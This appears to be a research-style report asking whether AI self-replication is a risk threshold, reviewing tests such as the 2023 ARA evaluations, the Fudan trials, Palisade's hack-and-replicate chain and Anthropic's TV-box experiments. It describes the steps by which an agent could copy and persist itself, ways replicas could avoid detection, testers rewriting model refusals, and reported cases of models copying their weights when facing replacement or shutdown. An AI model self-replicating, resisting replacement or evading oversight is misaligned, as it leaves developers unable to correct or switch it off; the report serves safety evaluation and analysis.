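# Is self-replication a threshold in AI risk? What tests of single steps and of the full chain show

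## How an AI system could copy itself, and how this is tested

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. A language model consists of a large file and ordinary programs that run it, and people copy such files between computers every day. Developers now also connect language models to software that lets them operate a computer, so a model might do the copying itself. Safety researchers test for this ability because copies running in places unknown to their developers would be hard to find and shut off, a concern Nolan (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

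### What there is to copy

The core of a language model is its weights, a file of numbers that training has adjusted until the model predicts text well. Engineers also call these numbers parameters and usually measure a model's size by how many it has. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 360 million parameters takes up about 0.7 gigabytes; compressed to half a byte per parameter, it fits in under 0.3, according to *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026). *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for language teaching on cheap home computers, lists a model with 3 billion parameters at 2.02 gigabytes after the same compression. Nolan reports that some of the largest commercial models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, which would take up more than ten terabytes at two bytes each.

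To run a model, a program has to load its weights into memory and do the arithmetic that turns an input text into an output text. This is called inference, and a program that performs it on request is an inference server. The hardware needs enough memory to hold the weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts such hardware into data centers full of specialized chips (mostly GPUs), consumer machines such as desktop computers, and "edge" devices such as phones and internet-connected gadgets. A model that is too big for one device can sometimes run on several. Nolan describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic divided a 26-billion-parameter model among 15 Android TV boxes, which together ran it slowly. A box of this type sells for about $55 and has 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model on its own.

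A running model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to use them. A model and a harness together make an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple harness. It sends the model a goal and a list of actions. The model may write some reasoning, then names an action, such as a computer command. The harness executes the command, adds it and its result to the text, and sends the whole text back to the model for the next round.

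Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model normally cannot read its own weights, so it cannot copy itself to another machine by writing them out. But if the harness gives an agent access to the file system where its weights are stored, the agent could copy the file and start a new instance.

Most agents have no access to their own weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so whoever runs one has the file. The strongest commercial models stay on their makers' servers, and outsiders exchange text with them through an interface (an API). An agent built on one of these closed models can run commands on a customer's machine without having access to its own weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group Palisade, tested both open and closed models. The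 closed models could not send their own weights anywhere, so the researchers had them copy an open model's weights instead. Whether that is *self*-replication is open to dispute. The same question applies to the agents described in the essay *Personality self-replicators*, which would copy only the few text files that define them and keep using a model hosted elsewhere.

### The steps in order

To get from one running system to two, an agent has to work through roughly the following.

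1. Obtain a machine. The agent needs a computer with enough memory and the right to run commands on it. It might rent one, which takes money and an account, or break into one, or use one that somebody has handed to it.
2. Obtain the weights. For an open-weight model this is trivial. For a closed one it means stealing the file from the company that guards it.
3. Move the weights. The agent can send the file across the network, or have the new machine download a public copy. In most of the successful runs that Air and colleagues recorded the agent sent the file directly; in some it found a public copy without any hint from the researchers. Size is the difficulty here. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubt that anyone could push hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network without generating suspicious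 traffic, and Hintze likewise expects covert copying of current large models to be easy to detect. The point has much less force against a file of 2 gigabytes.
4. Start the model. The agent has to install inference software that suits the new hardware and get the weights to load. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study behind the TV boxes, report that a model of 9 billion parameters managed this on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.
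5. Start the harness. The agent copies it over, connects it to the new model and passes on an instruction. Without an instruction the new model would sit idle, which is why Air and colleagues count the prompt among the things to copy, along with weights and harness.
6. Keep running. The replica, as the new running copy is called, has to survive restarts, crashes, unpaid bills and administrators who notice it.
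7. Repeat. If the replica makes a further replica, that is chain replication, and each round is a hop.

Some attempts can skip steps. An agent that already has an account on a second computer starts at step 2, and for an open-weight model a single download can cover steps 2 and 3. Much of the disagreement about published results comes down to which of the seven steps the testers did for the agent beforehand.

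### The 2023 report

In August 2023, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published the first report of tests for these abilities. They worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization; the team has since become a separate nonprofit, METR. They studied a broader ability than copying, which they called "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). A system has ARA to the extent that it can do all four of these things by itself: make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself, and notice when a strategy fails and switch to another.

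Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights off that list. They wanted a standard that would still be informative about risk if the weights had already leaked, since the agent could then get them the way anyone else could. They cared about ARA because it would make a system's other dangers hard to bound. An evaluator would have to consider what the system could accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

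Researchers built four agents from GPT-4, a pre-release version of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and gave each agent twelve tasks. The easiest was to search a file system for a password. Tasks of medium difficulty included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and getting an open model to run on a rented server. The hardest were to trick a consenting student out of a password by email, with the testers intercepting the messages, and to retrain an open model to handle longer texts. Humans graded each of the 48 runs as complete, partially complete or not complete.

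The team chose tasks that were easier than ARA. An agent that could replicate and adapt in the real world should be able to solve most or all of the twelve, so an agent that failed them was very probably not capable of ARA. Passing all twelve would not show that an agent was capable of ARA, because it might still be unable to combine them.

The agents solved only the easiest tasks. They often wrote sensible plans and carried out many single steps, then got stuck when something went wrong. In one task, which corresponds closely to step 6 above, the agent had to make sure that its harness would restart within five minutes if the server rebooted or the program crashed. The agent built on Claude wrote a restart script, but it guessed the harness's location incorrectly instead of checking it. It then set out to test the script by killing the harness. This would have shut down the agent itself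 if the testers had not put a simulated harness on that machine.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from capable of ARA. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* later reproduced results from the study with a home-made agent. Kinniment and colleagues were much less confident about future agents. Better harnesses, further training or larger models could each change the result, and their tests could not rule out that the next generation would be capable of ARA. Their data already included a small sign of improvement, as the released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the pre-release version, although OpenAI had described the training in between as aimed at making the model more helpful and less harmful.

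### Whether it can and whether it would

The agents of 2023 often refused to continue, particularly with the email task. When they did, a human overseer changed text such as "I cannot complete this task" to "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model continued from there. In one run of the email task, the overseer did this ten times, for about 6% of the agent's actions. The team made these edits because it wanted to know what the agents were able to do, and a refusal would have hidden that.

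It is now standard to distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries without being told to. Air and colleagues measured capability, and their success rate depends on how refusals are counted. They instructed an agent built on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model, to break into a prepared machine and copy itself there. The agent refused in 77 of 124 runs. Of the remaining 47 runs, 9 ended in a working replica, which the study reports as a success rate of 19%. Counting all 124 runs, the rate would be 7%. The 19% figure is the better measure of capability, since a person with the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing.

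Neither figure measures propensity, because all of these agents were ordered to replicate. To measure propensity, researchers have to observe what agents do without such an order. Air and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to this. In one, from 2025, over half of the models tested attempted to replicate when they had access to a cluster of machines and came under operational pressure. In the other, from 2024, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. A system could score high on one measure and low on the other, for example if it can replicate when asked but would never do so unprompted. Capability and propensity therefore call for different remedies.

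### Testing a step and testing the chain

A step test examines one part of replication by itself, with the other parts supplied or left out. In the rented-server task of 2023, for example, the testers gave the agent a cloud account, and the model it had to install, GPT-J, was free to download. The agent had to configure a server, install the software and write a little code. Success would have shown that it could start a model on a new machine, but not that it could get the machine or stay there.

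RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, extended this approach to 20 families of tasks, which cover obtaining resources, stealing model weights, installing the model on new machines and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and that the tasks were scored separately and never combined into one run.

Those scores are pass@10, and the measure needs some care. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

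pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If p is one in fifteen, pass@10 is about 50%, so an agent can score 50% even though it fails fourteen times out of fifteen. Whether this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. An agent can fail to install some software nine times and succeed on the tenth without anyone noticing, but nine failed break-ins may well alert the machine's owner.

In a full-chain test, one run must complete every step from the first instruction to a working replica. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) argued for such tests because earlier work had mostly measured a set of related skills. In the Palisade experiment, for example, the agent received a single prompt. It had to break into a second machine, which the researchers had set up with one easily exploited weakness and no defenses, then copy the weights and harness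 across and start them. A run counted as a success if the replica answered requests. The researchers tracked each run's progress through eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. The transition rate is the share of runs reaching one milestone that also reach the next.

A model can do much better on tests of single steps than on tests of the full chain. Zhou and Freeman found in October 2026 that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. They estimated from small models' rate of improvement that such models would replicate end to end in their simplified tests by the end of the year. How well does success on the steps predict success on the full chain, and do models usually complete the chain soon after they can do each step?

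A larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did complete the chain in that study. Starting from one machine in a simulated network of eight, it reached all eight in four out of five trials. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, who objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had explicitly told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. His complaint applies in some degree to every experiment so far, because testers always do part of the work, which leaves open what a success shows about the system itself.

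Both questions rest on a third, about why anyone should single out self-replication from the many abilities AI systems are acquiring. If it is a threshold, a system that crosses it would then pose a different kind of risk from one that has not, so it matters a great deal how near current systems are. Knowing precisely how near they are is less useful if self-replication is one more skill that improves by degrees.

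## What counts as self-replication

Self-replication can be adequately described as an AI making "a working copy of itself on another machine without human help", but researchers interpret nearly every word of that description differently. Some count a copy that never runs. They also disagree about how separate the second machine must be, what "itself" includes, and how much a person may help. Borderline cases are the best way to settle these points because each one requires a decision about what counts.

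*SOCK*, a benchmark for self-replication (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), gives its lowest grade of replication to an agent that copies a file but does not start it. That seems too generous. A file that no program has loaded cannot do anything, so a replica has to run.

### The December 2024 trials

It is harder to say whether the copy has to be on a second machine, and the best-known claim that AI systems can already replicate depends on the answer. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), by four researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, makes that claim and sets four conditions for success. A running system has to create another with the same functionality, the new one has to stay alive, it has to be separate from the original, and no human may intervene. "Alive" meant that both the harness and an inference server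 with the model loaded were running.

The researchers tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, ten times each. The agent started in a folder containing all its components, including the model's weights, the harness code and scripts for starting both. In each round, the harness required the model to write down its understanding of the situation, what it still lacked, what it had found out and its next three steps, and then name a command. Neither agent refused in any trial. The one built on Qwen succeeded in 9 of its 10 trials and the one built on Llama in 5.

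A run could take more than 30 rounds. Most commands were routine, such as listing files, reading a script, checking whether a network port was free, or starting a program. But one agent found that the machine had none of the three usual tools for checking ports, so it wrote its own in Python and spent about seven rounds debugging it. Some failures were basic. In three trials, the agent built on Llama never worked out how to replicate; it might, for example, start a dummy server instead of the model. Another agent failed many times to start the new model, suspected a port conflict, and killed its own inference server, which ended its run.

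In all these trials, agents were instructed to replicate "as a running instance on the local device". The original and the copy shared one machine with eight GPUs, and none of the four conditions required moving the weights. An agent could succeed by starting the same two programs a second time from files that were already there. Switching off that machine stops both copies, and its owner knows where it is. The copy is an extra process on a computer and should not count as self-replication in any sense relevant to losing track of a system.

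Pan and colleagues began with two computers on a local network, and they report that compressed versions of the models copied themselves from one to the other. For security, they then ran the counted trials on a single isolated machine. They give no success rate for the runs between two computers, so the 50% and 90% success rates are for the easier task of copying within one machine.

### The March 2025 trials

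Three months later, a slightly larger Fudan team published *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which addresses part of this objection. The new definition requires the copy to run "on a target device which it has access to". The agent ran in one container, a kind of lightweight virtual machine, and had to set up its copy in another.

The prompt contained the address and passkey for a login service, which the researchers had built to resemble the way a cloud company lets a customer start a server. When the agent presented the passkey, the service started the second container and returned its address. The agent then had to move its code and weights across, install any software the new container lacked, and start the inference server and the harness, all without a written procedure. The researchers left the scripts for starting both programs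 in the folder, but they deleted some entries from the list of required software so that an agent that only followed the list would fail.

Each run had a time limit of two hours for models with more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes for smaller ones. A run counted as a success if both programs were running in the second container and the new agent answered a greeting from the tester.

The team tested 32 systems ten times each, using models with between 1 billion and 123 billion parameters. Eleven systems succeeded at least once. The best results included 7 successes out of 10 for both a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters and Mistral Large, with 123 billion. The smallest model the researchers highlighted as successful was a Qwen2.5 with 14 billion, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer. The reporting is careless in places. The researchers put that model's success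 rate at 30% in one passage and 10% in another, and they sometimes give the number of successful systems as nine instead of eleven. Success rates rose with general ability, and this broad pattern doesn't depend on those figures. The correlation with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.69, and no system that scored below 39 succeeded.

The researchers also tested one of the stronger systems, built on Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, on harder variants of the task. It replicated into containers with missing tools, occupied ports or too little disk space, deleting existing files when space was short. In another variant, the agent read a notice that a new version would replace it, with an instruction to keep the system and its processes running during the upgrade. It copied itself to another server, although nobody had mentioned replication. The researchers describe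 successful runs but give no success rates, so the results show that such behavior can occur but not how often.

Both containers ran on one physical server, so unplugging it would have stopped both the original and the copy. The March 2025 study distinguishes three degrees of separateness: the replica can have its own process, its own software environment or its own hardware. Only a replica with its own hardware is fully on another machine, but in a test, the work the agent had to do matters more than whether the hardware is shared. The second container had its own files, lacked some of the software, and was reachable only through a network address. An agent that can set up a copy there has done most of what it would have to do on a separate computer, apart from sending the weights over a slower and possibly monitored connection. It therefore makes sense to accept such a container as a stand-in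 for another machine. The December 2024 trials had no such stand-in, since the agent never had to leave the machine it was on.

### Whether this passed a red line

The Fudan researchers based their conclusion on two premises, that prominent people and governments have said AI systems must not be able to self-replicate, and that the systems they tested did so. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the team's project page, collects these statements, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a declaration by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and the ministerial statement from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Pan and colleagues add that the leading AI companies place self-replication at the top of their own risk scales, and that the two models in the study ranked well below the best commercial ones of the time, so stronger models could presumably self-replicate too.

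Whether a system has crossed the line depends on what the people who drew it meant by self-replication. Bengio, Hinton and their co-signatories wrote that no system should be able to copy itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". Approval matters little here, because a system that can copy itself when ordered to can also do so without orders. Assistance matters more, since in both studies a person had supplied the machine. OpenAI's highest risk level, as quoted in the March 2025 study, was still more demanding. One way for a model to reach it was to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. Copying itself into a container that somebody has provided is part of that, and probably not the hardest part. The Asilomar text calls for strict control over systems designed to replicate but doesn't forbid them. The March 2025 trials therefore show that several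 systems met the Fudan team's own definition, but OpenAI's threshold, at least, was higher.

### Was the task too easy?

Many readers were unimpressed by *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. In a forum thread about the paper (Greg_Colbourn, 2024), Joseph Miller wrote that replication in this sense was not an especially hard programming task. He said the agent could only copy itself within a machine it already had, and that to spread like a virus it would need money or the ability to break into servers. Will Howard added that the agent had ready-made scripts to run, and that ordinary computer viruses have long copied themselves without AI. Together, they object that an agent typed about 30 routine commands, on a machine it had permission to use, in only ten trials per model.

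The small number of trials is the least serious of these criticisms. With ten trials, a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 60% to 98% for nine successes and from 24% to 76% for five, so even the ranking of the two models from December 2024 is uncertain. But a single genuine success is enough to support the claim that some systems can replicate. A small sample is more likely to miss this ability than to show it falsely. A system that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6% chance (0.75^10) of failing ten times in a row, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded in March 2025 may well have been able to replicate.

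The Fudan University researchers can answer the charge that their task was trivial by pointing out that other laboratories' models had failed at similar tasks. They quote Google DeepMind's finding that neither of two Gemini models completed any task in its evaluation, and OpenAI's remark that o3-mini had silently left major parts of its tasks undone. The Fudan team attributes its success to a better harness, with more planning in each round. That may be right, but the tasks also differed. Agents in the other laboratories' tests had to install an unfamiliar model such as Mistral 7B, or write a server that checked its users through the Bitcoin network, while Fudan's agents had start scripts written for exactly the model they were copying. Neither Fudan study ran o1 or a Gemini model in the Fudan harness, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the harness and how much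 from the scripts.

The researchers have a better answer on access. They treat getting access to a machine as a separate ability from copying onto it, and note that people already give agents logins to other computers, for instance to look after servers. An agent may also come across a password in a file. Suppose an agent uses its owner's login to set up a copy of itself on the owner's second server overnight. It would be strange to deny that the agent replicated, even though it didn't break into anything. Air and colleagues write at one point that an agent must hack its target to be capable of self-replication, but that would exclude an agent that earned some money and rented a server, which might be harder to stop than one that broke in. They also describe the Fudan result as self-replication with direct access to the target. Granted access should therefore not disqualify a result, but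 it must be reported next to the success rate, because Miller is right that these agents never had to find a machine for themselves.

As Howard's remark about viruses suggests, a model self-replicates only if its own outputs direct the copying. Someone could write an ordinary virus that carries a language model, and the model would then end up on many machines without having done anything itself.

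### Whose weights, and where they run

In the 2023 task in which an agent had to get GPT-J running on a rented server, success would have produced a different AI system from the agent that set it up. The same goes for the Claude and GPT models that installed Qwen weights in the Palisade experiment. The March 2025 study gives a good argument for leaving such cases out. An exact copy inherits the ability to make the next copy, whereas an installed model has only its own abilities, which may be much weaker. If a strong agent installs a weak model, the strong agent's success rate applies only to that one hop. Although the agent hasn't replicated, its success is still evidence of skill, since an agent that can install another model's weights could probably install its own if it obtained them.

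The agent can send its weights to the new machine or have that machine download a public copy. Either method can count as self-replication, and Zhou and Freeman allow for both.

A harder case is an agent that copies its harness but not its model. The agents in *Personality self-replicators* would need to copy only about 50 kilobytes of files, because the rest of the harness is open-source software. If told to copy itself, such an agent could use its owner's account to rent a virtual server, install the public software, upload its files in about a second and start the new instance. The two agents would then have the same instructions and history, and both would send requests to the same company's model.

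It is unclear whether an agent and its copy count as two systems when both depend on the same outside model. Pan and colleagues excluded closed models from their trials because the original and the copy would both stop if the maker turned off its server. *Personality self-replicators* lists several ways to shut such agents down, including hosting companies closing the rented server and model providers blocking the calls. The author concedes that an agent could switch to another provider, or to an open-weight model that someone else hosts. That makes a single company's refusal less effective, but the copies still stop working whenever they have no access to an outside model. They could be a nuisance on a large scale, much like computer viruses, and deserve separate monitoring, but they don't raise the problem of a model running where nobody can reach it.

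*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily the two get mixed up. Its definition of self-replication requires an agent to copy its weights, code and runtime environment onto other machines. In the test, agents had to keep an online service responsive as requests piled up, and the paper counted it as replication when an agent increased the number of running copies of its own service. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 100%, but this was not self-replication by the paper's own definition, because the closed models in this test ran outside the cluster of machines and no Claude weights were copied. The agent gave one command to the software that manages the cluster, and that software copied only the part of the service that calls Claude.

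The results are more useful as evidence of whether a model limits its copying. In ten trials each, an agent built on Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters always made more copies than the job needed, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports a similar objection, about a model running elsewhere, to Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices.

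### A replica that goes no further

Some replicas answer questions but never make a copy of their own. Air and colleagues still count such runs as successes and test chain replication separately. The Fudan definitions are stricter, because a copy with "the same functionality" should be able to replicate too. But a reply to a greeting was enough to pass the Fudan test, and that only shows that the two programs are running. Pan and colleagues tried a chain in December 2024 by instructing the agent to replicate and to tell the new instance to do the same. Both models succeeded at least once, again on one machine and without a reported rate.

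Air and colleagues have the more practical rule, which counts a replica even if it never copies itself. Chain replication is a stronger result. Whether a replica can copy itself depends partly on its surroundings. It may be unable to reach a third machine, or its hardware may be barely sufficient to run it. A definition that required a second generation would make the first copy's status depend on those conditions.

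### Levels instead of a yes or no

A scale may help with the many borderline cases. Raizada and colleagues propose two, one for how far a copy gets and one for how firmly it stays.

| Level | Replication | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies a file within its own folder | Ends with the program that started it |
| 1 | Starts a new process on the same machine | Continues as a hidden process or background service |
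| 2 | Copies to a neighboring container or virtual machine | Restarts on a schedule |
| 3 | Transfers to a remote machine | Builds itself into the system and restarts automatically |
| 4 | Spreads across a network | Sits in the core of the operating system |
| 5 | Manages copies on many systems | Sits beneath the operating system or in the hardware |

The benchmark has five tasks, none of them above level 2 on either scale. Eight models attempted all five, and 26 of the 40 attempts succeeded. Each task also yields a score, which with the published settings is

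R = 100 · g · D · V · S · I · e^(−P).

Here g is 1 for a success and at most 0.5 for a failed attempt, depending on how far it got. D grows with the number of generations, V with speed and S with stealth. I is the average of ratings for reasoning, tool use and recovery from errors. P is a penalty for using resources, and an agent that uses up its full budget of just one resource has its score halved. A model's overall score is the geometric mean over the five tasks, so one very low score lowers it sharply.

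Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, yet they tied for first place with a score of 52.76. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed all five but came last with 7.58, because it was slow and wasteful on two of them. Raizada and colleagues say the score measures efficiency, so it can't also measure whether a model is able to replicate.

A deeper problem is that the tasks do not match the levels. The task for replication level 2 requires the agent to copy its code into a neighboring container and report the location, but the copy does not have to be started. Two of the level 1 tasks accept a harmless command or script in place of a copy of the agent. None of the five tasks involves moving model weights, and none of the tested models would have fit within the default disk limit of about one gigabyte. An agent could therefore reach level 2 on both scales without ever producing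 a running copy of itself.

Better tasks would fix some of these problems, and the two scales do draw a useful distinction. They put the counted trials of December 2024 at level 1 and those of March 2025 at level 2, a difference that the phrase "self-replicating" hides. Scoring persistence separately is also sensible, because a copy that disappears at the next restart is a much smaller problem than one that comes back. But a single scale for replication has to rank things that don't belong in one order. It isn't clear whether an agent that copies itself to a distant server with a password from the testers has done more or less than one that gets into a neighboring container without help. A yes-or-no definition, with the conditions stated plainly, keeps the information that a level would obscure.

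### The definition

In this report, an AI system replicates itself when its own outputs direct the setup of a running copy of its weights and harness on another machine, and the copy keeps working if the original stops. Nobody may carry out or correct a step once the run has begun. People may supply things beforehand, such as access, scripts or a target without defenses, but any report of the result should list them. In a test, a separate container or virtual machine can count as another machine if the agent has to reach it over a network.

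| Case | Example | Self-replication? |
|---|---|---|
| A file copied but not run | The lowest level in the benchmark by Raizada and colleagues | No, because nothing is running |
| A copy started on the same machine | The counted trials by Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | No, because there is no second machine |
| A copy started on a machine to which people gave access | The March 2025 study | Yes, with access and start scripts supplied and the second machine simulated |
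| Another model's weights installed | The GPT-J task of 2023 | No, because the new system is a different one |
| A copied harness that uses a model elsewhere | The agents in *Personality self-replicators* | No, because the weights have not been copied |
| A replica that cannot copy itself again | A single successful hop in the tests by Air and colleagues | Yes, but not chain replication |

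## What it would mean for replication to be a threshold

People who call self-replication a threshold may mean that AI systems will acquire the ability suddenly, that systems with the ability can do a new kind of harm, or that developers and governments should act once a system has it. Each of these claims could be true without the other two, so evidence for one doesn't automatically support the others.

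### A jump, a new kind of harm, a line for action

Air and colleagues found what looks like a jump in ability. They asked three releases of Claude Opus to break into a prepared machine and get a Qwen model running there. Excluding refusals, Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. But the kind of harm these agents could do did not change, because they were installing a publicly available model on a machine the researchers had set up. The result also did not oblige anyone to act, since by February 2026 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a rule that would delay a release because of replication alone.

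The kind of harm can also change without a jump in ability. A disease dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average and spreads if each infects 1.1, although the two germs may hardly differ. Similarly, gradual improvement could carry an AI system past a point where the consequences become very different. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous abilities, has two levels that help define such a change. An ability at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ability at the "Critical" level brings a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector" with no ready precedent.

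A threshold for action can be useful even if crossing it brings no sudden jump in risk and no new kind of harm. A town may have good reason to set a speed limit of 50 kilometers per hour, although driving at 51 is much like driving at 49. Anthropic (2023) set a similar threshold in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which called for stricter safeguards for any model that achieved 50% aggregate success on a list of tasks related to replication. Anthropic described such a model as showing "early signs" of the ability. The company wanted its safeguards ready before the danger arrived, so the number could be somewhat arbitrary and did not have to mark a difference in kind between models.

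The claim about harm matters most, because a sudden gain in ability is alarming only if it leads to harm, and a rule that slows down a company has to be justified by the harm it would prevent.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that replication brings a new kind of harm runs roughly like this:

1. A system that can replicate can run outside its developer's machines.
2. Once it does, no single party can switch it off.
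3. New copies appear faster than people remove them.
4. The copies do harm or resist correction.

If all four premises are true, people could not stop the harm by going back to where it started. A company that finds a serious fault in its chatbot today can withdraw it, but no one could withdraw a population of copies on other people's machines. In that sense, the harm would be of a new kind. The argument needs all four premises. For instance, the copies would eventually disappear if the third were false, and there would be little reason to worry about them if the fourth were.

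Premise 1 looks true by definition, because a replica runs on another machine and that machine could belong to anyone. The premise matters because developers of closed models rely heavily on controlling their own servers, where they can watch what a model does and block some of its actions. OpenAI warns that a model able to get around such restrictions and act on its own for long periods could weaken the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk.

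However, skill at copying is not enough to get a model off its developer's machines, and it is not always needed. A closed model also has to obtain its weights, which it may be unable to do even if it is excellent at setting up servers. An open-weight model is outside its developer's machines from the day it is released. For open-weight models, replication instead removes the need for a person to start each copy and keep it running, which is a real change but a smaller one than the word "escape" suggests.

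The experiment by Air and colleagues best illustrates premise 2. They started an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, on a rented server in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a server in the United States, from there to one in Finland, and from there to one in India. The servers came from three cloud providers. Each replica had its own weights and did not depend on the others, so switching off the Canadian server would not have stopped the other three. If the machines had belonged to strangers, anyone who wanted to end the spread would have had to find every copy.

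Copies without a single off switch can still be shut down, because each owner can switch off their own machine. In 2014, police forces and companies worked together to shut down GameOver Zeus, a network of hijacked computers that also had no central point of control. The job would be easier if the copies needed rare hardware. Air and colleagues concede that only a small fraction of the servers reachable over the internet have suitable GPUs, and the companies that rent out such servers usually know who their customers are. In the experiment, the researchers had rented all four machines and ended the run after the third hop, so one party could switch off every copy. Premise 2 becomes more plausible as capable models shrink, because they could then run on ordinary devices, whose millions of owners mostly never check what is running on them.

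Premise 3 rests on the fact that each replication in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median time for a company to detect an intruder is 10 days, a figure that Air and colleagues take from the security firm Mandiant. They also explain that detection might be hard because the signs a replicating agent leaves, such as very large file transfers and unusual use of GPUs, are routine at any company that works with AI. Their agents also varied how they moved the weights and set up each replica, so defenders could not look for one fixed pattern.

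But the two numbers measure different things. An agent needs 30 to 60 minutes when someone has already pointed it at a suitable machine with an easy weakness. Air and colleagues left out the search for such machines, which they think would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The 10 days are a median over intrusions of all kinds, many of them designed to avoid notice. A copied model has to occupy expensive hardware to do anything, so an owner may well notice it sooner. Premise 3 depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of new replicas that one replica makes before someone removes it, and neither figure gives R.

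For premise 4, there are two routes to harm. People might release a replicating agent on purpose, as criminals and some governments already do with malicious software, and the copies would do the harm they were told to do. Or an agent might replicate on its own initiative. To explain why it might, Air and colleagues repeat the old argument that an agent with almost any long-term goal does better if it survives, controls more resources and avoids shutdown. A copy may also escape correction without having such motives. A developer that finds a flaw in a model can retrain the version on its own servers but can't update a copy it can't locate, so the flaw stays in that copy indefinitely.

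The weakness of premise 4 is that the ability to copy itself doesn't give a system a harmful purpose or the skill to carry it out. A copy might do no harm beyond using someone's electricity. Whether systems replicate unprompted is a separate question, and Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. So the premise is plausible where people release the agent deliberately and much less certain where they don't. This makes the overall argument stronger as a warning about misuse than about rogue machines.

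### Three test cases

Three systems, each with some of the relevant properties and not others, help to show how much work each premise does.

| Case | Runs outside its maker's machines | No single off switch | Outpaces removal | Does harm or resists correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary computer worm | Yes | Usually | For a time | Yes |
| A very capable model that cannot reach its own weights | No | No | No | Possibly |
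| A weak model that copies itself but does little else | Yes | Yes, once it has spread | Only where few people look | A little |

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. The Slammer worm of January 2003 reached tens of thousands of servers, most of them within about ten minutes. It had no intelligence, but it met all four premises, at least for a while. If the premises were enough to establish a new kind of harm, the world would have crossed this threshold long before anyone built a large language model.

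Many security experts make a version of this point. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that the mechanism in the Palisade study is very familiar to anyone who has studied malware. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, called the replicating agent "a worm with a planner attached". In *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) also considers the threat less novel than it seems.

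They are right that self-copying software is old, but the planner could matter a good deal. Slammer exploited a single flaw, and servers with the fix Microsoft had released six months earlier were safe from it. In the Palisade chain, each of the three target machines had a different weakness, which the agent had to find without being told what it was. Fixing one flaw would not necessarily stop such an agent. An ordinary worm spreads faster than people can remove it until they learn its method, but an agent that can find new methods might keep outpacing removal.

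OpenAI's "net new" criterion captures the difference. It covers only outcomes that nobody could have brought about with the tools of 2021, at least not at the same scale, at the same cost or with the same people behind them. Plain copying clearly doesn't meet this criterion, but copying that adapts to what defenders do might. The evidence that current agents could adapt like this is thin, since the Palisade targets had one easy weakness each and no defenders. Human malware authors also release new versions when the old ones stop working, so even adaptive copying may differ only in speed and cost.

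The second case, a very capable model that cannot reach its own weights, fails at the first premise but may still be the most dangerous of the three. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI judged that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model with that skill could do enormous damage while running only on its maker's servers, so severe harm does not require replication. The maker could still withdraw the model, which would prevent further harm but not undo the harm already done.

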